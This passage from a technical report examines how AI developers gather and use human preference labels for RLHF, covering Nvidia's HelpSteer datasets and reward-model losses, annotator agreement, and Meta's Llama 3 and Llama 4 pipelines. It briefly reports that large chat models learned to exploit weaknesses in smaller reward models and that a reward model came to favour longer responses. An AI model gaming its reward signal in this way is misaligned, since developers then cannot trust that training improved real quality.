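Zhipu stopped reporting the count and the filtering after 2024, and by GLM-5 its description of general training no longer mentioned annotators comparing responses. The InternLM team gave more detail about its annotators and a count that includes only human judgements. Neither team reports how many annotators took part or how often they agreed.

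The contrast is partly due to the type of document. *ChatGLM-RLHF* and the POLAR paper each study a training method, so they had to describe the labels to explain their results. The GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 reports cover whole models, from pre-training to software for agents, and give general reinforcement learning only a few paragraphs. The POLAR paper does not establish that the laboratory used the method to train any chat model it released.

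## Nvidia's Nemotron reports and the open HelpSteer datasets

Nvidia, best known for its chips, also trains language models called Nemotron and releases them for anyone to download. It has released many of the human judgements behind them too, in a series of datasets called HelpSteer. The papers on these datasets include full annotation guidelines, the names of the vendors and figures for inter-annotator agreement, none of which Google or Zhipu has published.

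### The 98% figure for Nemotron-4 340B

Nvidia's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) covers a family of models with 340 billion parameters. Nvidia reports that models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. Annotators supplied about 20,000 items. Half were for SFT, and the other half formed the HelpSteer2 dataset, which Nvidia used to train a reward model and again in preference training.

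Nvidia does not show the calculation, but the sizes of its training sets allow a rough check. It used about 800,000 coding examples and 200,000 general examples for SFT, then 160,000 and 300,000 preference pairs in two later stages. The 20,000 human-annotated examples are 1.4% of that 1.46 million total, so the claim holds. But it depends heavily on the coding examples, without which the human share would be about 3%, or more if the two sets of preference pairs overlap.

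The 20,000 items also don't include human work that Nvidia took from existing datasets. Some prompts came from real conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations. Nvidia also trained on human-annotated questions about documents. "Synthetic" in this report therefore refers mainly to the responses and preference labels, while the prompts came from both people and models.

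### How 10,000 rated pairs rank a much larger set

In the original HelpSteer2 dataset, annotators scored each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Nvidia replaced the last layer of its 340-billion-parameter base model with one that outputs five numbers, and trained the model to predict the annotators' scores. The overall reward is a weighted sum of the five predicted scores.

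Nvidia argues that this kind of reward model is better than a Bradley–Terry model at distinguishing helpful responses from merely long ones, because it learns length as a separate quality. Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, its scores can also be interpreted individually, which makes them suitable for filtering. Nvidia discarded synthetic conversations that scored below a set minimum.

To build preference pairs, Nvidia had several intermediate versions of its chat model answer each prompt. If a prompt had a checkable answer, such as the solution to a maths problem, an automatic check decided which response was correct. For other prompts, Nvidia first used an LLM judge, which compared each pair twice with the order swapped. Nvidia kept only pairs where both verdicts matched. It later used the reward model instead, because the reward model was right on 87% of the hard chat pairs in RewardBench, while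 the LLM judge was right on 54%, which is close to guessing.

Nvidia used the first 160,000 pairs for DPO. The remaining 300,000 were for a new method, reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which also takes account of how much better the chosen response is. Its loss is:

σ(b) × log( σ(b)/σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) × log( (1 − σ(b))/(1 − σ(a)) )

Here b is the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses, and a is the quantity inside σ in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has moved the chat model towards the chosen response. Suppose the reward model scores the chosen response half a point higher. The RPO loss is zero when a is also 0.5, and it rises to 0.22 if training pushes a to 2. Over the same change in a, the DPO loss falls from 0.47 to 0.13, even though the rejected response was nearly as good.

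In most comparisons, the reward model decided which response won and how far training should separate the two. The RPO set has about 30 pairs for every pair in HelpSteer2. The annotators' influence was therefore much larger than a 2% share of the data suggests, though it was indirect. Any consistent bias in their ratings could spread to hundreds of thousands of labels.

According to Lambert's textbook, no open model has both fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Nemotron-4 340B is nearly an exception, because anyone can download HelpSteer2 and read how Nvidia collected it.

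### From ratings to comparisons

Nvidia had a commercial reason to pay people for these judgements. Datasets such as UltraFeedback use GPT-4 as the judge, but *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that model providers' terms often forbid customers from using the outputs to build competing models.

*HelpSteer* (2023) introduced the first dataset, which about 200 contractors at the vendor Scale AI annotated. They took a training course that ended with a test on 35 responses. One annotator rated each response in the dataset. For HelpSteer2, Nvidia used about 1,000 annotators, all in the United States, and at least three rated each response. If the first three helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points, two more annotators rated the response. The dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each. It excludes non-English prompts and prompts that contain code, because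 the annotators were not expected to be able to judge them. Nvidia and Scale AI discarded about half of the annotations they collected.

The same annotators also compared the two responses directly, and Nvidia released these comparisons four months later. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a scale from −3 (response 1 is much better) to +3 (response 2 is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators could not declare a tie, but they could mark both responses as invalid. They wrote a justification for each choice.

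The comparisons contain information that the ratings miss. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Yet a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0% on RewardBench, while one trained on the comparisons with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss scored 91.5%. Nvidia improved the second result by multiplying the loss by the strength of the preference:

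−m × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

The strength m is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". If the reward model scores a "much better" response one point above the other, the loss is 3 × 0.31, or 0.94. Under Meta's margin method for Llama 2, with a margin of 3, the loss would be 2.13. Nvidia's version gives strong preferences more weight without requiring a particular gap between the two scores. A reward model trained this way scored 92.7% on RewardBench from an ordinary starting point and 93.7% when it was first trained on the ratings. A further adjustment raised the score to 94.1%, the highest on the leaderboard in October 2024.

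### HelpSteer3-Preference and its annotators

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparisons to subjects that the earlier annotators could not judge. The dataset has 40,476 samples, compared with 9,125 in HelpSteer2-Preference. Of these 40,476, 18,638 are general, 4,918 cover science and maths, 8,857 involve code and 8,063 are in languages other than English. Seventeen models from several developers generated the responses, and three to five annotators judged each pair.

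More than 6,400 annotators took part. Scale AI managed the annotators for the three English-language subsets, and Translated, a translation company, managed those for the multilingual subset. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science subset, work experience in software engineering for the code subset, and fluency in the relevant language for the multilingual subset. For general prompts, 57.3% of annotators were in the United States. For code, the largest shares were in the United States (25.3%), India (19.9%) and Egypt (15.4%).

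Nvidia reports a total of 77 countries and regions. Its list includes two country codes each for Britain ("GB" and "UK") and Greece ("GR" and "EL"), so the true number is probably slightly lower.

The annotators could use a search engine to check facts but could not use LLM tools. Both vendors took steps to enforce this ban, but Nvidia does not describe them or report how many annotators broke it. Nvidia states that Translated's active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, and that Scale AI takes into account the project, the skills required and the local cost of living when setting pay. It gives no pay rates for either company.

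### What the guidelines ask for

The annotation guidelines take up several pages. Annotators first decide whether to skip a task. If they continue, they rate each response from 1 to 5 on five qualities, explain its helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words, and then compare the two responses with a shorter justification. The comparison follows an order of priority:

1. Overall helpfulness, which should agree with the preference and determine its strength.
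2. Correctness and completeness, especially whether the response follows the instructions and gets the facts right.
3. Coherence and clarity, including useful formatting.
4. Length, which normally matters only if the responses are tied on everything above.
5. Complexity of language, which is also a tiebreaker.

Annotators have to weigh the seriousness of mistakes instead of counting them. In one example, a user asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. Annotators should prefer a response that names the right team but gets the date and city wrong over one that gets the date and city right but names the wrong team, even though the first has two mistakes and the second has one.

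The rules for preference strength leave more room for judgement. "Slightly better" is for a difference of up to one point in helpfulness, "better" is for one or two points, and "much better" is for at least two, so a two-point difference can be labelled either "better" or "much better". If the responses are otherwise equal, the annotator should slightly prefer the shorter one.

Nvidia searched the written justifications for words associated with each quality, which gives a partial check on whether annotators followed these priorities. About 49% mentioned correctness, a similar share mentioned coherence, and 31% contained a word about length or detail. That last share is high for something that should rarely affect the result. However, some of those words, such as "comprehensive", could be praise for completeness, so the search does not establish that annotators ignored the guidelines.

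Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference were told to skip requests for unsafe content, requests for medical, legal or financial advice, and questions about the assistant's own identity. The dataset therefore contains little human judgement about when a model should refuse, and Nvidia has had to cover these subjects in other ways.

### How five labels become one

Nvidia removes a sample if any annotator marked both responses as invalid. It then keeps the three labels closest together for each remaining sample. If these differ by more than two points, it discards the sample. Otherwise it averages them and rounds to the nearest whole number.

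| Labels from the annotators | Three closest | Spread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2, +1, +2, +2, +2 | +2, +2, +2 | 0 | +2 |
| −2, +1, +2 | −2, +1, +2 | 4 | Discarded |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | 2 | 0 |
| −2, −2, −2, +2, +2 | −2, −2, −2 | 0 | −2 |

The first two samples contain the same dissenting label of −2. Nvidia drops only that label when there are five annotators, but discards the whole sample when there are three. The third sample has an overall preference of zero. Nvidia includes such samples in the public dataset but does not use them to train Bradley–Terry reward models. In the fourth, two of the five annotators preferred the other response, but the final data include only the three labels that agree exactly.

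A sample with five labels always passes the test, even if the labels split three to two and the two groups disagree strongly. The scale has three options on each side and no zero, so at least three of the five labels are on the same side and at most two points apart. The test therefore removes only samples with three or four labels.

### What an agreement of 0.89 measures

Nvidia reports a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference. Kappa compares the disagreement between annotators with the disagreement that would occur by chance:

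κ = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The weighted version weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-step difference on the scale counts nine times as much as a one-step difference. Nvidia describes any value above 0.8 as strong.

The figure for HelpSteer3-Preference was calculated after outlying labels and the most disputed samples had been removed. Such filtering can raise agreement considerably, as the earlier datasets show. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw labels. Keeping the three closest labels and removing the disputed samples raised it to 0.843, and then removing samples with an overall preference of zero raised it to 0.878. For helpfulness ratings in HelpSteer2, kappa rose from 0.465 to 0.791, although part of that increase came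 from clearer instructions and from dropping unreliable annotators.

Filtering alone can produce high measured agreement. If three annotators chose among the six options at random, their kappa would be about zero, but in 28% of samples their labels would fall within two points of one another by chance. Keeping only those samples would raise kappa to about 0.8, even though the labels would still be random.

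Nvidia's annotators were plainly not choosing at random, since a raw kappa of 0.489 is well above zero and the spread test removed only 10% of tasks from HelpSteer2-Preference. But HelpSteer3's filtered kappa of 0.890 doesn't show how often two annotators would agree on a new pair of responses. The dataset's raw kappa and the share of samples discarded would help readers estimate this, but Nvidia publishes neither. It credits the high figure to strict recruitment and quality control as well as filtering, without separating their effects.

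The comparison with the previous dataset is also uneven. Nvidia compares 0.890 for HelpSteer3-Preference with 0.878 for HelpSteer2-Preference, but only the 0.878 figure excludes samples with an overall preference of zero. The more comparable figure for HelpSteer2-Preference therefore appears to be 0.843.

The filtering may still be reasonable, since a reward model probably learns more from clear cases than from contradictory ones. But it removes genuine differences in taste along with careless labels, and someone using the finished dataset can't tell which removals were which.

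### Two vendors, two patterns of labels

Annotators in the three subsets that Scale AI managed most often gave an overall preference near −2 or +2. In the multilingual subset, which Translated managed, preferences were most often close to zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts were easier, because these came from ShareGPT conversations before April 2023, when users may have expected less of chatbots.

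| Data | Vendor | Source of prompts | Most common preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Mostly ShareGPT | Near 0 |
| General and science | Scale AI | WildChat | Near −2 and +2 |
| Code | Scale AI | ShareGPT | Near −2 and +2 |
| Multilingual | Translated | ShareGPT | Near 0 |

Neither explanation fits every row. Scale AI also supplied the labels for HelpSteer2-Preference, which cluster near zero. The labels for the code prompts do not cluster near zero, although those prompts came from ShareGPT. Perhaps Scale AI changed its training between the two projects, or the difference in difficulty affects only some subjects. Nvidia could have tested this by sending the same samples to both vendors, but does not report doing so.

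The pattern affects training because Nvidia again used the loss that weights each pair by preference strength, so a pair labelled +2 counts twice as much as one labelled +1. If one vendor's annotators tend to choose stronger labels for the same difference in quality, their pairs will influence the reward model more. Meta had already seen large differences between vendors in the Llama 2 project, but had not published the label distributions outsiders would need to look for a cause.

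### Results from the reward models

Nvidia's main results for ordinary reward models are 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. RM-Bench tests whether a reward model can spot small errors in a response without being distracted by style. JudgeBench tests whether it can recognise correct answers in areas such as maths and reasoning. Both results are about ten points above the best earlier ones Nvidia cites.

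They belong to two different models. Nvidia trained the first only on the multilingual subset and the second only on the English ones.

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual subset | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| English subsets | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All subsets | 78.5% | 68.9% |

The model trained on all 40,000 or so samples did worse on both tests than either of the others.

The main difference between the first two models was how length affected their accuracy. When both responses in a pair were concise, each model chose the correct one about 85% of the time. When the incorrect response was longer, accuracy fell to 59.8% for the English model but only to 78.3% for the multilingual model. The guidelines had told annotators to ignore length in most cases, but the English model still learned to favour longer responses.

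The English reward model was better for training, although the multilingual one scored higher on RM-Bench. Nvidia used each to train Llama 3.3 70B, which began with a score of 62.4 on Arena Hard, a test of difficult prompts from real users. The English model raised the score to 87.0 and the multilingual one raised it to 69.8. An LLM judge scores Arena Hard, and LLM judges can favour long answers too, so the gains may overstate how much people would prefer the trained models.

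Nvidia also trained generative reward models on the same labels. The best scores were 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, again from different models. When a model judged each response 32 times and averaged its scores, the best results rose to 85.5% and 78.6%. Training a generative model on the full dataset took 3,264 hours on an eight-processor machine, compared with 30 hours for an ordinary reward model. Judging a response also took over 100 times as much computing, and in May 2025 Nvidia considered generative models much less practical for RLHF.

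### HelpSteer3 in the Nemotron 3 models

By December 2025, Nvidia was using a generative reward model for RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the company built it from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-235B and trained it on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and part of a dataset of 140,000 human votes from Arena. The synthetic data helps cover the unsafe requests that HelpSteer3's annotators skipped. The Arena voters did not work under Nvidia's guidelines. Nvidia does not report how many of their votes it kept, so the total number of human judgements is unknown.

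The reward model reads two responses, reasons about their strengths and weaknesses, and then predicts a helpfulness score from 1 to 5 for each and a ranking from 1 to 6. Nvidia trained it by reinforcement learning with the reward:

R = −10F − |p₁ − h₁| − |p₂ − h₂| − |p_rank − h_rank|

Here p is a prediction and h is the corresponding score in the training data. F is 1 if the output breaks the required format, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the data give the two responses scores of 4 and 2, with a ranking of 2. If the model predicts 3, 2 and a ranking of 3, its reward is −2. A perfect prediction gets 0. The formula does not score the written reasoning, which *R-Align* found to be important for how well RLHF works later.

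During RLHF, the chat model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 judgements, so Nvidia arranged the responses in a circle and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which takes 16. It then averaged the scores from each response's two comparisons. This made the method practical, but a response's score depends partly on which neighbours it has.

The chat model's hidden reasoning kept getting longer, even though the reward model saw only the final answers. Nvidia added a bonus for responses that were short compared with others to the same prompt, and an extra bonus for the shortest if its quality was in the top fifth. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. The bonuses come from a rule written by Nvidia's researchers rather than from annotators' preferences.

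*Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same data and the same kind of reward model, but compares every pair of responses. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (April 2026), Nvidia adds "principles", written criteria that the reward model applies when it compares responses. Nvidia uses them to guide the chat model on safety and on questions about its identity, two subjects that HelpSteer3's annotators skipped. The training data again include HelpSteer3, Arena votes and "some more recently collected human preference data". Nvidia does not give the new set's size, vendor or guidelines, though it published all three for HelpSteer3.

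*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (June 2026) covers a model with 550 billion parameters. Nvidia found that larger chat models were increasingly able to exploit weaknesses in smaller reward models, and that generative reward models reduced the problem without solving it. It therefore built a new generative reward model from Ultra and trained it on more data. In describing this reward model, Nvidia does not state where the additional data came from or how many labels people made.

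Annotators' choices also take a longer path to Ultra, passing through two other models first. The reward model trains a "chat teacher", one of more than ten specialised models. Ultra then writes its own responses and learns to match the probabilities that the relevant teacher gives to each word or piece of a word.

Human preferences also enter at an earlier stage, through Ultra's SFT data. Nvidia had Zhipu's GLM-5 write several responses to each chat prompt and used a generative reward model to pick the best. Any human preferences that shaped GLM-5 could therefore also influence Ultra.

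## Meta's six annotation rounds for Llama 3 and the shorter account of Llama 4

For Nemotron-4 340B, Nvidia had people rate about 10,000 pairs of responses and used a reward model for most of the later comparisons. Meta instead used annotators' comparisons directly in the preference training of Llama 3, its 2024 family of downloadable models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), by Meta's Llama team, describes six rounds of annotation and how the company used the labels. The paper is mainly about the largest model, which has 405 billion parameters.

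### What annotators did in each round

In each round, Meta collected new comparisons, trained better models and gave those models to the annotators for the next round. The annotators' work had four steps:

1. They held a conversation with Meta's models, writing a prompt at each turn.
2. Two different models answered each prompt. Meta had several in use at once, with different training data and methods, so that the responses would vary and some models could specialise in areas such as code.
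3. The annotator chose one response and graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better" than the other.
4. For some prompts, the annotator then improved the chosen response, either by rewriting it or by telling the model what to change.

The fourth step produces a ranking of three responses: edited > chosen > rejected. The edited version can teach the model something that neither original response contained, such as the right date for a historical event. When an annotator gives feedback instead of editing, the model writes the new text, so some "edited" responses are partly written by AI. Meta does not report how many responses annotators edited or which method they used more often.

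Meta checked the quality of the data and sent the annotators feedback. As the models improved, Meta made the prompts more complex in areas where the models still did poorly. Labels from the sixth round therefore probably reflect harder judgements than those from the first.

### Which labels Meta used

In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons available at that point, but used mainly the newest batches to train the chat model with DPO. Training on many kinds of responses, including poor ones from early models, helps a reward model. For DPO, Meta wanted pairs of responses closer to what the current chat model would produce.

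For both purposes, Meta used only pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better". Its helpfulness reward model for Llama 2 had done little better than guessing on the weakest preferences, which helps explain this choice. Nvidia weighted the loss by preference strength, and Meta's rule is equivalent to a weight of zero for the two weaker grades and one for the two stronger grades.

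Meta does not report what share of the labels this rule removed. The share may have grown over the six rounds, because two good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. The number of comparisons that annotators made could therefore be much larger than the number that influenced the model.

Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing power and gave better results, especially on instruction-following tests such as IFEval. InternLM2's score on IFEval had fallen during PPO.

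Meta made two changes to DPO. It excluded formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a message, from the loss. These tokens appear in both responses, so the ordinary loss pushes their probability up and down at the same time, and Meta had seen models repeat themselves or stop abruptly. It also added a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely:

loss = DPO loss + 0.2 × (−log π(chosen))

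Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and that of the rejected response by 7. With β at 0.1, the DPO loss is 0.47, the same as if the chosen response had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 3. If Meta does not adjust the new term for length, the term adds 0.4 to the loss in the first case and subtracts 0.4 in the second. The term therefore discourages the side effect Lambert describes, in which both responses become less likely.

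### Shares and lengths without a total

Meta gives the following breakdown of the human preference data:

| Type of data | Share of comparisons | Average turns per conversation | Average tokens in the prompt | Average tokens in a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General English | 81.99% | 4.1 | 36.4 | 271.2 |
| Coding | 6.93% | 3.2 | 113.8 | 462.9 |
| Multilingual | 5.19% | 1.8 | 77.1 | 420.9 |
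| Reasoning and tools | 5.89% | 1.6 | 46.6 | 129.9 |
| All | 100% | 3.8 | 44.5 | 284.0 |

In Llama 3's preference data, the conversation so far plus one response averages about 1,040 tokens. An annotator who read the conversation and both responses would therefore read roughly 1,300 tokens per comparison, compared with about 950 for ChatGLM. For a coding comparison, the total would be about 2,100 tokens.

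Meta's description of post-training gives neither the number of comparisons nor the number of annotators, which makes the percentages in the breakdown hard to interpret. If Meta had collected as many comparisons as for Llama 2, about 1.4 million, the multilingual share would be roughly 74,000. Divided equally among the seven languages besides English that Meta targeted, that would be about 10,500 each. With ten times as many comparisons, the percentages could be the same, but each language would have about 105,000.

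Meta says in its April 2024 model card for the first Llama 3 models that the fine-tuning data include "over 10M human-annotated examples". An example could be a comparison, a response that an annotator wrote for SFT, or one turn of a longer conversation. The card predates the 405-billion-parameter model, so the figure may leave out later rounds.

The newsletter Interconnects guessed, based on the Llama 2 figures and rumours, that Meta had spent $10 million to $20 million or more on preference data for the final model. That would buy 10 to 20 million labels at a dollar each, the lower end of Lambert's prices for 2026, or 1 to 2 million at ten dollars each. The guess is too imprecise to replace the missing count.

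Meta gives more detail about how people tested the finished model. It collected about 7,000 prompts, roughly 60% of them hard, and withheld them from the teams that trained the model. Annotators compared responses on a seven-point scale, and Meta counted a win only when they marked one response "better" or "much better". The 405-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta found that tone, structure and length strongly influenced these judgements, and it was training the model to improve all three.

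### Code, languages, tools and safety

Meta built two specialist models partly to get better annotations. It trained one on another trillion tokens, over 85% of them code, and the other on data that was 90% multilingual. Annotators then chose among responses from these models, which were better than those a general model would have produced.

When the model used tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, annotators compared individual messages instead of whole answers, because the model might send several messages before it finished a task. If both messages had serious problems, the annotator edited one. The model then continued the conversation from the chosen or edited message. Annotators could not rank or edit what the tools returned. Meta first trained the model on synthetic examples of tool use so that annotators would have less to correct, and moved from single steps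 to longer tasks as the model improved.

Labelling each message shows which step went wrong. If a model searches for the right thing but misreads the result, a comparison of final answers would count against the whole attempt. Annotators who label each message can favour the search and reject only the misreading. One task can also produce several labels.

For safety training, Meta mainly used human data from outside vendors, which the safety section does not name. It found that this data could contain errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the policies were subtle, and built AI-assisted tools to help check it. Meta also wrote a guideline on the tone of refusals. Its safety data includes adversarial prompts and "borderline" prompts, which sound dangerous but deserve a helpful answer, such as a question about how to "steal the spotlight" from a friend.

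### Human prompts with model-written answers

Meta also used the annotators' prompts for rejection sampling. Its best current model typically wrote 10 to 30 new responses to each prompt, and Meta used the highest-scoring one for SFT. Meta calls this stage "supervised", although a model wrote many of the responses.

Suppose annotators wrote 1,000 prompts and made one comparison for each. With 20 new responses per prompt, the reward model would score 20,000 responses and select 1,000. People would have written every prompt and made the comparisons used to train the reward model, but they would not have written or read any of the selected responses. The next model would learn from those responses, and annotators would judge its output in the following round.

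The SFT data for languages other than English show how little of the text people wrote directly:

| Source of the multilingual SFT data | Share |
|---|---|
| Existing datasets for other language tasks | 44.2% |
| Translated reasoning problems, originally synthetic | 34.6% |
| Annotators' prompts with responses chosen by the reward model | 18.8% |
| Human annotations by linguists and native speakers | 2.4% |

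The human share is 2.4% if we count only the last row, and 21.2% if we also count the data that began with annotators' prompts. The existing datasets may contain human work too.

For code, Meta generated over 2.7 million synthetic SFT examples. It saw annotation as a possible fix for the model's coding errors, but synthetic data cost less and did not depend on annotators' expertise. For about a million of these examples, programs checked the code and ran tests, and the model corrected its own failures. Meta also relied mostly on synthetic data for very long documents, because it considered them too tedious for people to read and annotate.

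Meta filtered the training data using both the reward model and Llama 3 as a judge. It kept an example if the reward model placed it in the top quarter or Llama 3 gave it full marks. The two methods often disagreed, and using both found more of the good examples in Meta's internal test. This suggests that the LLM judge could not simply replace a reward model trained on human labels. But some of the disagreement could come from the cut-offs. If Llama 3 gave full marks to 60% of examples, the two methods would disagree on at least 35% of all examples, even if they ranked them in the same order.

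Meta replaced more of the human labels for an experimental version of Llama 3 that could interpret images. Annotators compared responses on a seven-point scale and could correct the winner. Meta then added pairs that no person had compared. For some, a language model inserted small errors into good answers, such as a wrong number or object, and Meta labelled the altered version as rejected. Meta also used responses that lost during rejection sampling as rejected examples.

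### Llama 4 puts reinforcement learning at the centre

*The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement of its next family of models, describes a different order of training: a light SFT stage, then online reinforcement learning, then a light DPO stage. Meta found that too much SFT and DPO could limit the range of responses the model tried during reinforcement learning, which hurt its results in reasoning, code and maths.

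Meta therefore used Llama models as judges to label training examples by difficulty, and removed more than half of the SFT data as too easy. It removed 95% of the SFT data for Behemoth, a model with nearly two trillion parameters that was still in training. Llama models had already rated the difficulty of SFT examples for Llama 3, but there Meta describes prioritizing complex examples, not making cuts on this scale. Meta does not say how much of the discarded data came from people.

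During reinforcement learning, Meta repeatedly tested the model on its prompts and kept only those of medium or high difficulty. For Behemoth, it also removed prompts with "zero advantage", where no response did better than the others. If a model solves a problem in all eight of its attempts, for example, every attempt gets the same reward, so training can't favour successful attempts over failed ones as it could if the model had solved the problem only three times.

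Meta does not explain in the announcement where the rewards came from. They could be verifiable rewards for maths and code, scores from a reward model trained on human preferences, or a mixture. Meta then used DPO to handle what it calls "corner cases related to model response quality", but does not say whether people labelled the preference pairs.

| Item | Llama 3 paper, 2024 | Llama 4 announcement, 2025 |
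|---|---|---|
| Main sequence | SFT and DPO, repeated over six rounds | Light SFT, online reinforcement learning, light DPO |
| Source of preference labels | Annotators, with some synthetic pairs for images | Not given |
| Strength of preference | Four grades for text | Not given |
| Breakdown by subject | Shares and average lengths | Not given |
| Reward model | Trained on human comparisons | Not described |
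| LLM judge | Rates quality and difficulty | Identifies easy examples for removal |

The account of Llama 4 is shorter partly because it comes from a launch announcement rather than a research paper. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a later compilation of public technical details, summarises post-training as the same three stages. Meta's score in a transparency index led by Stanford researchers also fell after Llama 3.

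### The version that Arena's voters saw

In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta reported a rating of 1417 on Arena, then called LMArena. The rating was for an "experimental chat version" of Maverick, one of the two models Meta released, and not for the version people could download.

LMArena responded within days. It said Meta should have made clearer that the submitted model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). It also published more than 2,000 comparisons from the site, added the downloadable version and promised to update its policies. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that the submitted model's name included "Experimental".

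The Decoder (2025) reported that in the published comparisons, the experimental model gave longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. Meta had treated similar habits as faults in the early rounds for Llama 3, when its team found too many emojis and exclamation marks in the training data and wrote rules to remove or change such examples. The experimental model's high rating suggests that voters did not mind this style much, but does not prove that the style won their votes.

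The newsletter AiNews reported that the downloadable Maverick ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the experimental version's rating did not carry over to the released model. The announcement does not describe how Meta tuned the experimental version or what preference data it used, so it is unclear how much of that rating came from formatting, length or better content.

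### Scale AI and the Muse models

In June 2025, Meta bought 49% of the annotation company Scale AI for $14.3 billion, according to FlowVideo's *Meta's Post-Llama Era Begins*. Alexandr Wang, Scale AI's chief executive, became Meta's chief AI officer. Meta had thanked Scale AI among its partners in the Llama 4 announcement without describing the company's role. Scale AI had also worked on preference data for Meta's competitors, supplying annotators to OpenAI for InstructGPT and to Nvidia for HelpSteer.

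Fortune (2026) reports that Meta also reorganised its own data work in March 2026, setting up an engineering group to build what an internal memo called "the data engine that helps our models get better, faster". The phrase could cover preference labels, but also many other kinds of data.

Meta's new AI laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Unlike the Llama models, it could not be downloaded, and the newsletter article *Life After Llama* lists its training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form for the European market, says that "external vendor networks and Meta personnel" curated and enriched the data. "Enriched" probably includes labelling, but the form repeats the same sentence for text, images and audio and does not separate preference data from the rest. It does not name the vendors or give the number of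 annotators or labels.

The form does show that Meta's use of customer data has changed. Meta stated in the Llama 3 card that neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data included Meta user data. For Muse Spark, Meta answers "Yes" when asked whether it trained on people's interactions with the model, but it does not say whether it turns their reactions into preference labels. Meta also used models to generate "ideal responses", so at least some of the synthetic data are responses.

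Meta has said that more than 1,000 physicians helped develop training data for health questions, according to Built In's *Muse Spark Is Meta's Biggest AI Bet Yet*. The physicians may have written, compared or corrected answers, so the number does not show how much preference data they produced.

Meta has emphasised scale and cost for its newer models. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), from October, attributes better performance on unfamiliar tasks to larger base models. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) describes November's Muse Ember as a cheap model for agents doing repetitive work.

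Meta returned to downloadable models in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters. Its model card, reproduced by arpecious in *Optime 30B*, describes the training data in almost the same words as the Muse Spark form. The card mentions reinforcement learning with rewards for safe and helpful behaviour, but not who or what supplied the rewards. Meta trained Glimmer to imitate Muse Spark, so Glimmer could inherit human preferences from it, as Gemma 3 could from its teacher. The card also lists judging other models' outputs as an intended use, which could pass those preferences on to other developers' models as AI feedback.

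## Apple, Microsoft and Amazon: three company pipelines since 2024

In July 2024, Meta reported training Llama 3 only on pairs that annotators had marked "better" or "significantly better". Apple described the models behind its Apple Intelligence features that month. It also used the weaker preferences but set lower targets for them. For Phi-4, introduced in December, Microsoft used GPT-4o instead of annotators to compare responses. Amazon announced its Nova models the same month and has published less about its preference data than Apple or Microsoft.

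### How Apple's reward model uses the strength of a preference

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covers a model with about 3 billion parameters that runs on Apple's devices and a larger one that runs on its servers. Annotators compared two responses to the same prompt and marked the better one as significantly, plainly, slightly or negligibly better. They also graded each response separately. For instruction following, truthfulness and harmlessness, they marked a major issue, a minor issue or no issue. They rated length as too verbose, too short or just right.

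Apple turned the strength into a target probability, p, and trained the reward model with this loss:

−p × log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) − (1 − p) × log σ(r_rejected − r_chosen)

| Strength of preference | Target p | Gap between scores that gives the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| Better | 0.85 | 1.73 |
| Slightly better | 0.75 | 1.10 |
| Negligibly better | 0.65 | 0.62 |

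In the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, p is always 1, so a wider gap always lowers the loss. Under Apple's formula, the loss rises again once the gap passes the target. If the reward model scores the chosen response three points higher, the loss for a "significantly better" pair is 0.20, which is about the minimum. For a "negligibly better" pair, it is 1.10, well above the minimum of 0.65, so training narrows the gap.

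Nvidia's RPO method also penalises a gap that is too wide, but it trains the chat model with a target taken from a reward model's scores, whereas Apple trained the reward model with a target from annotators.

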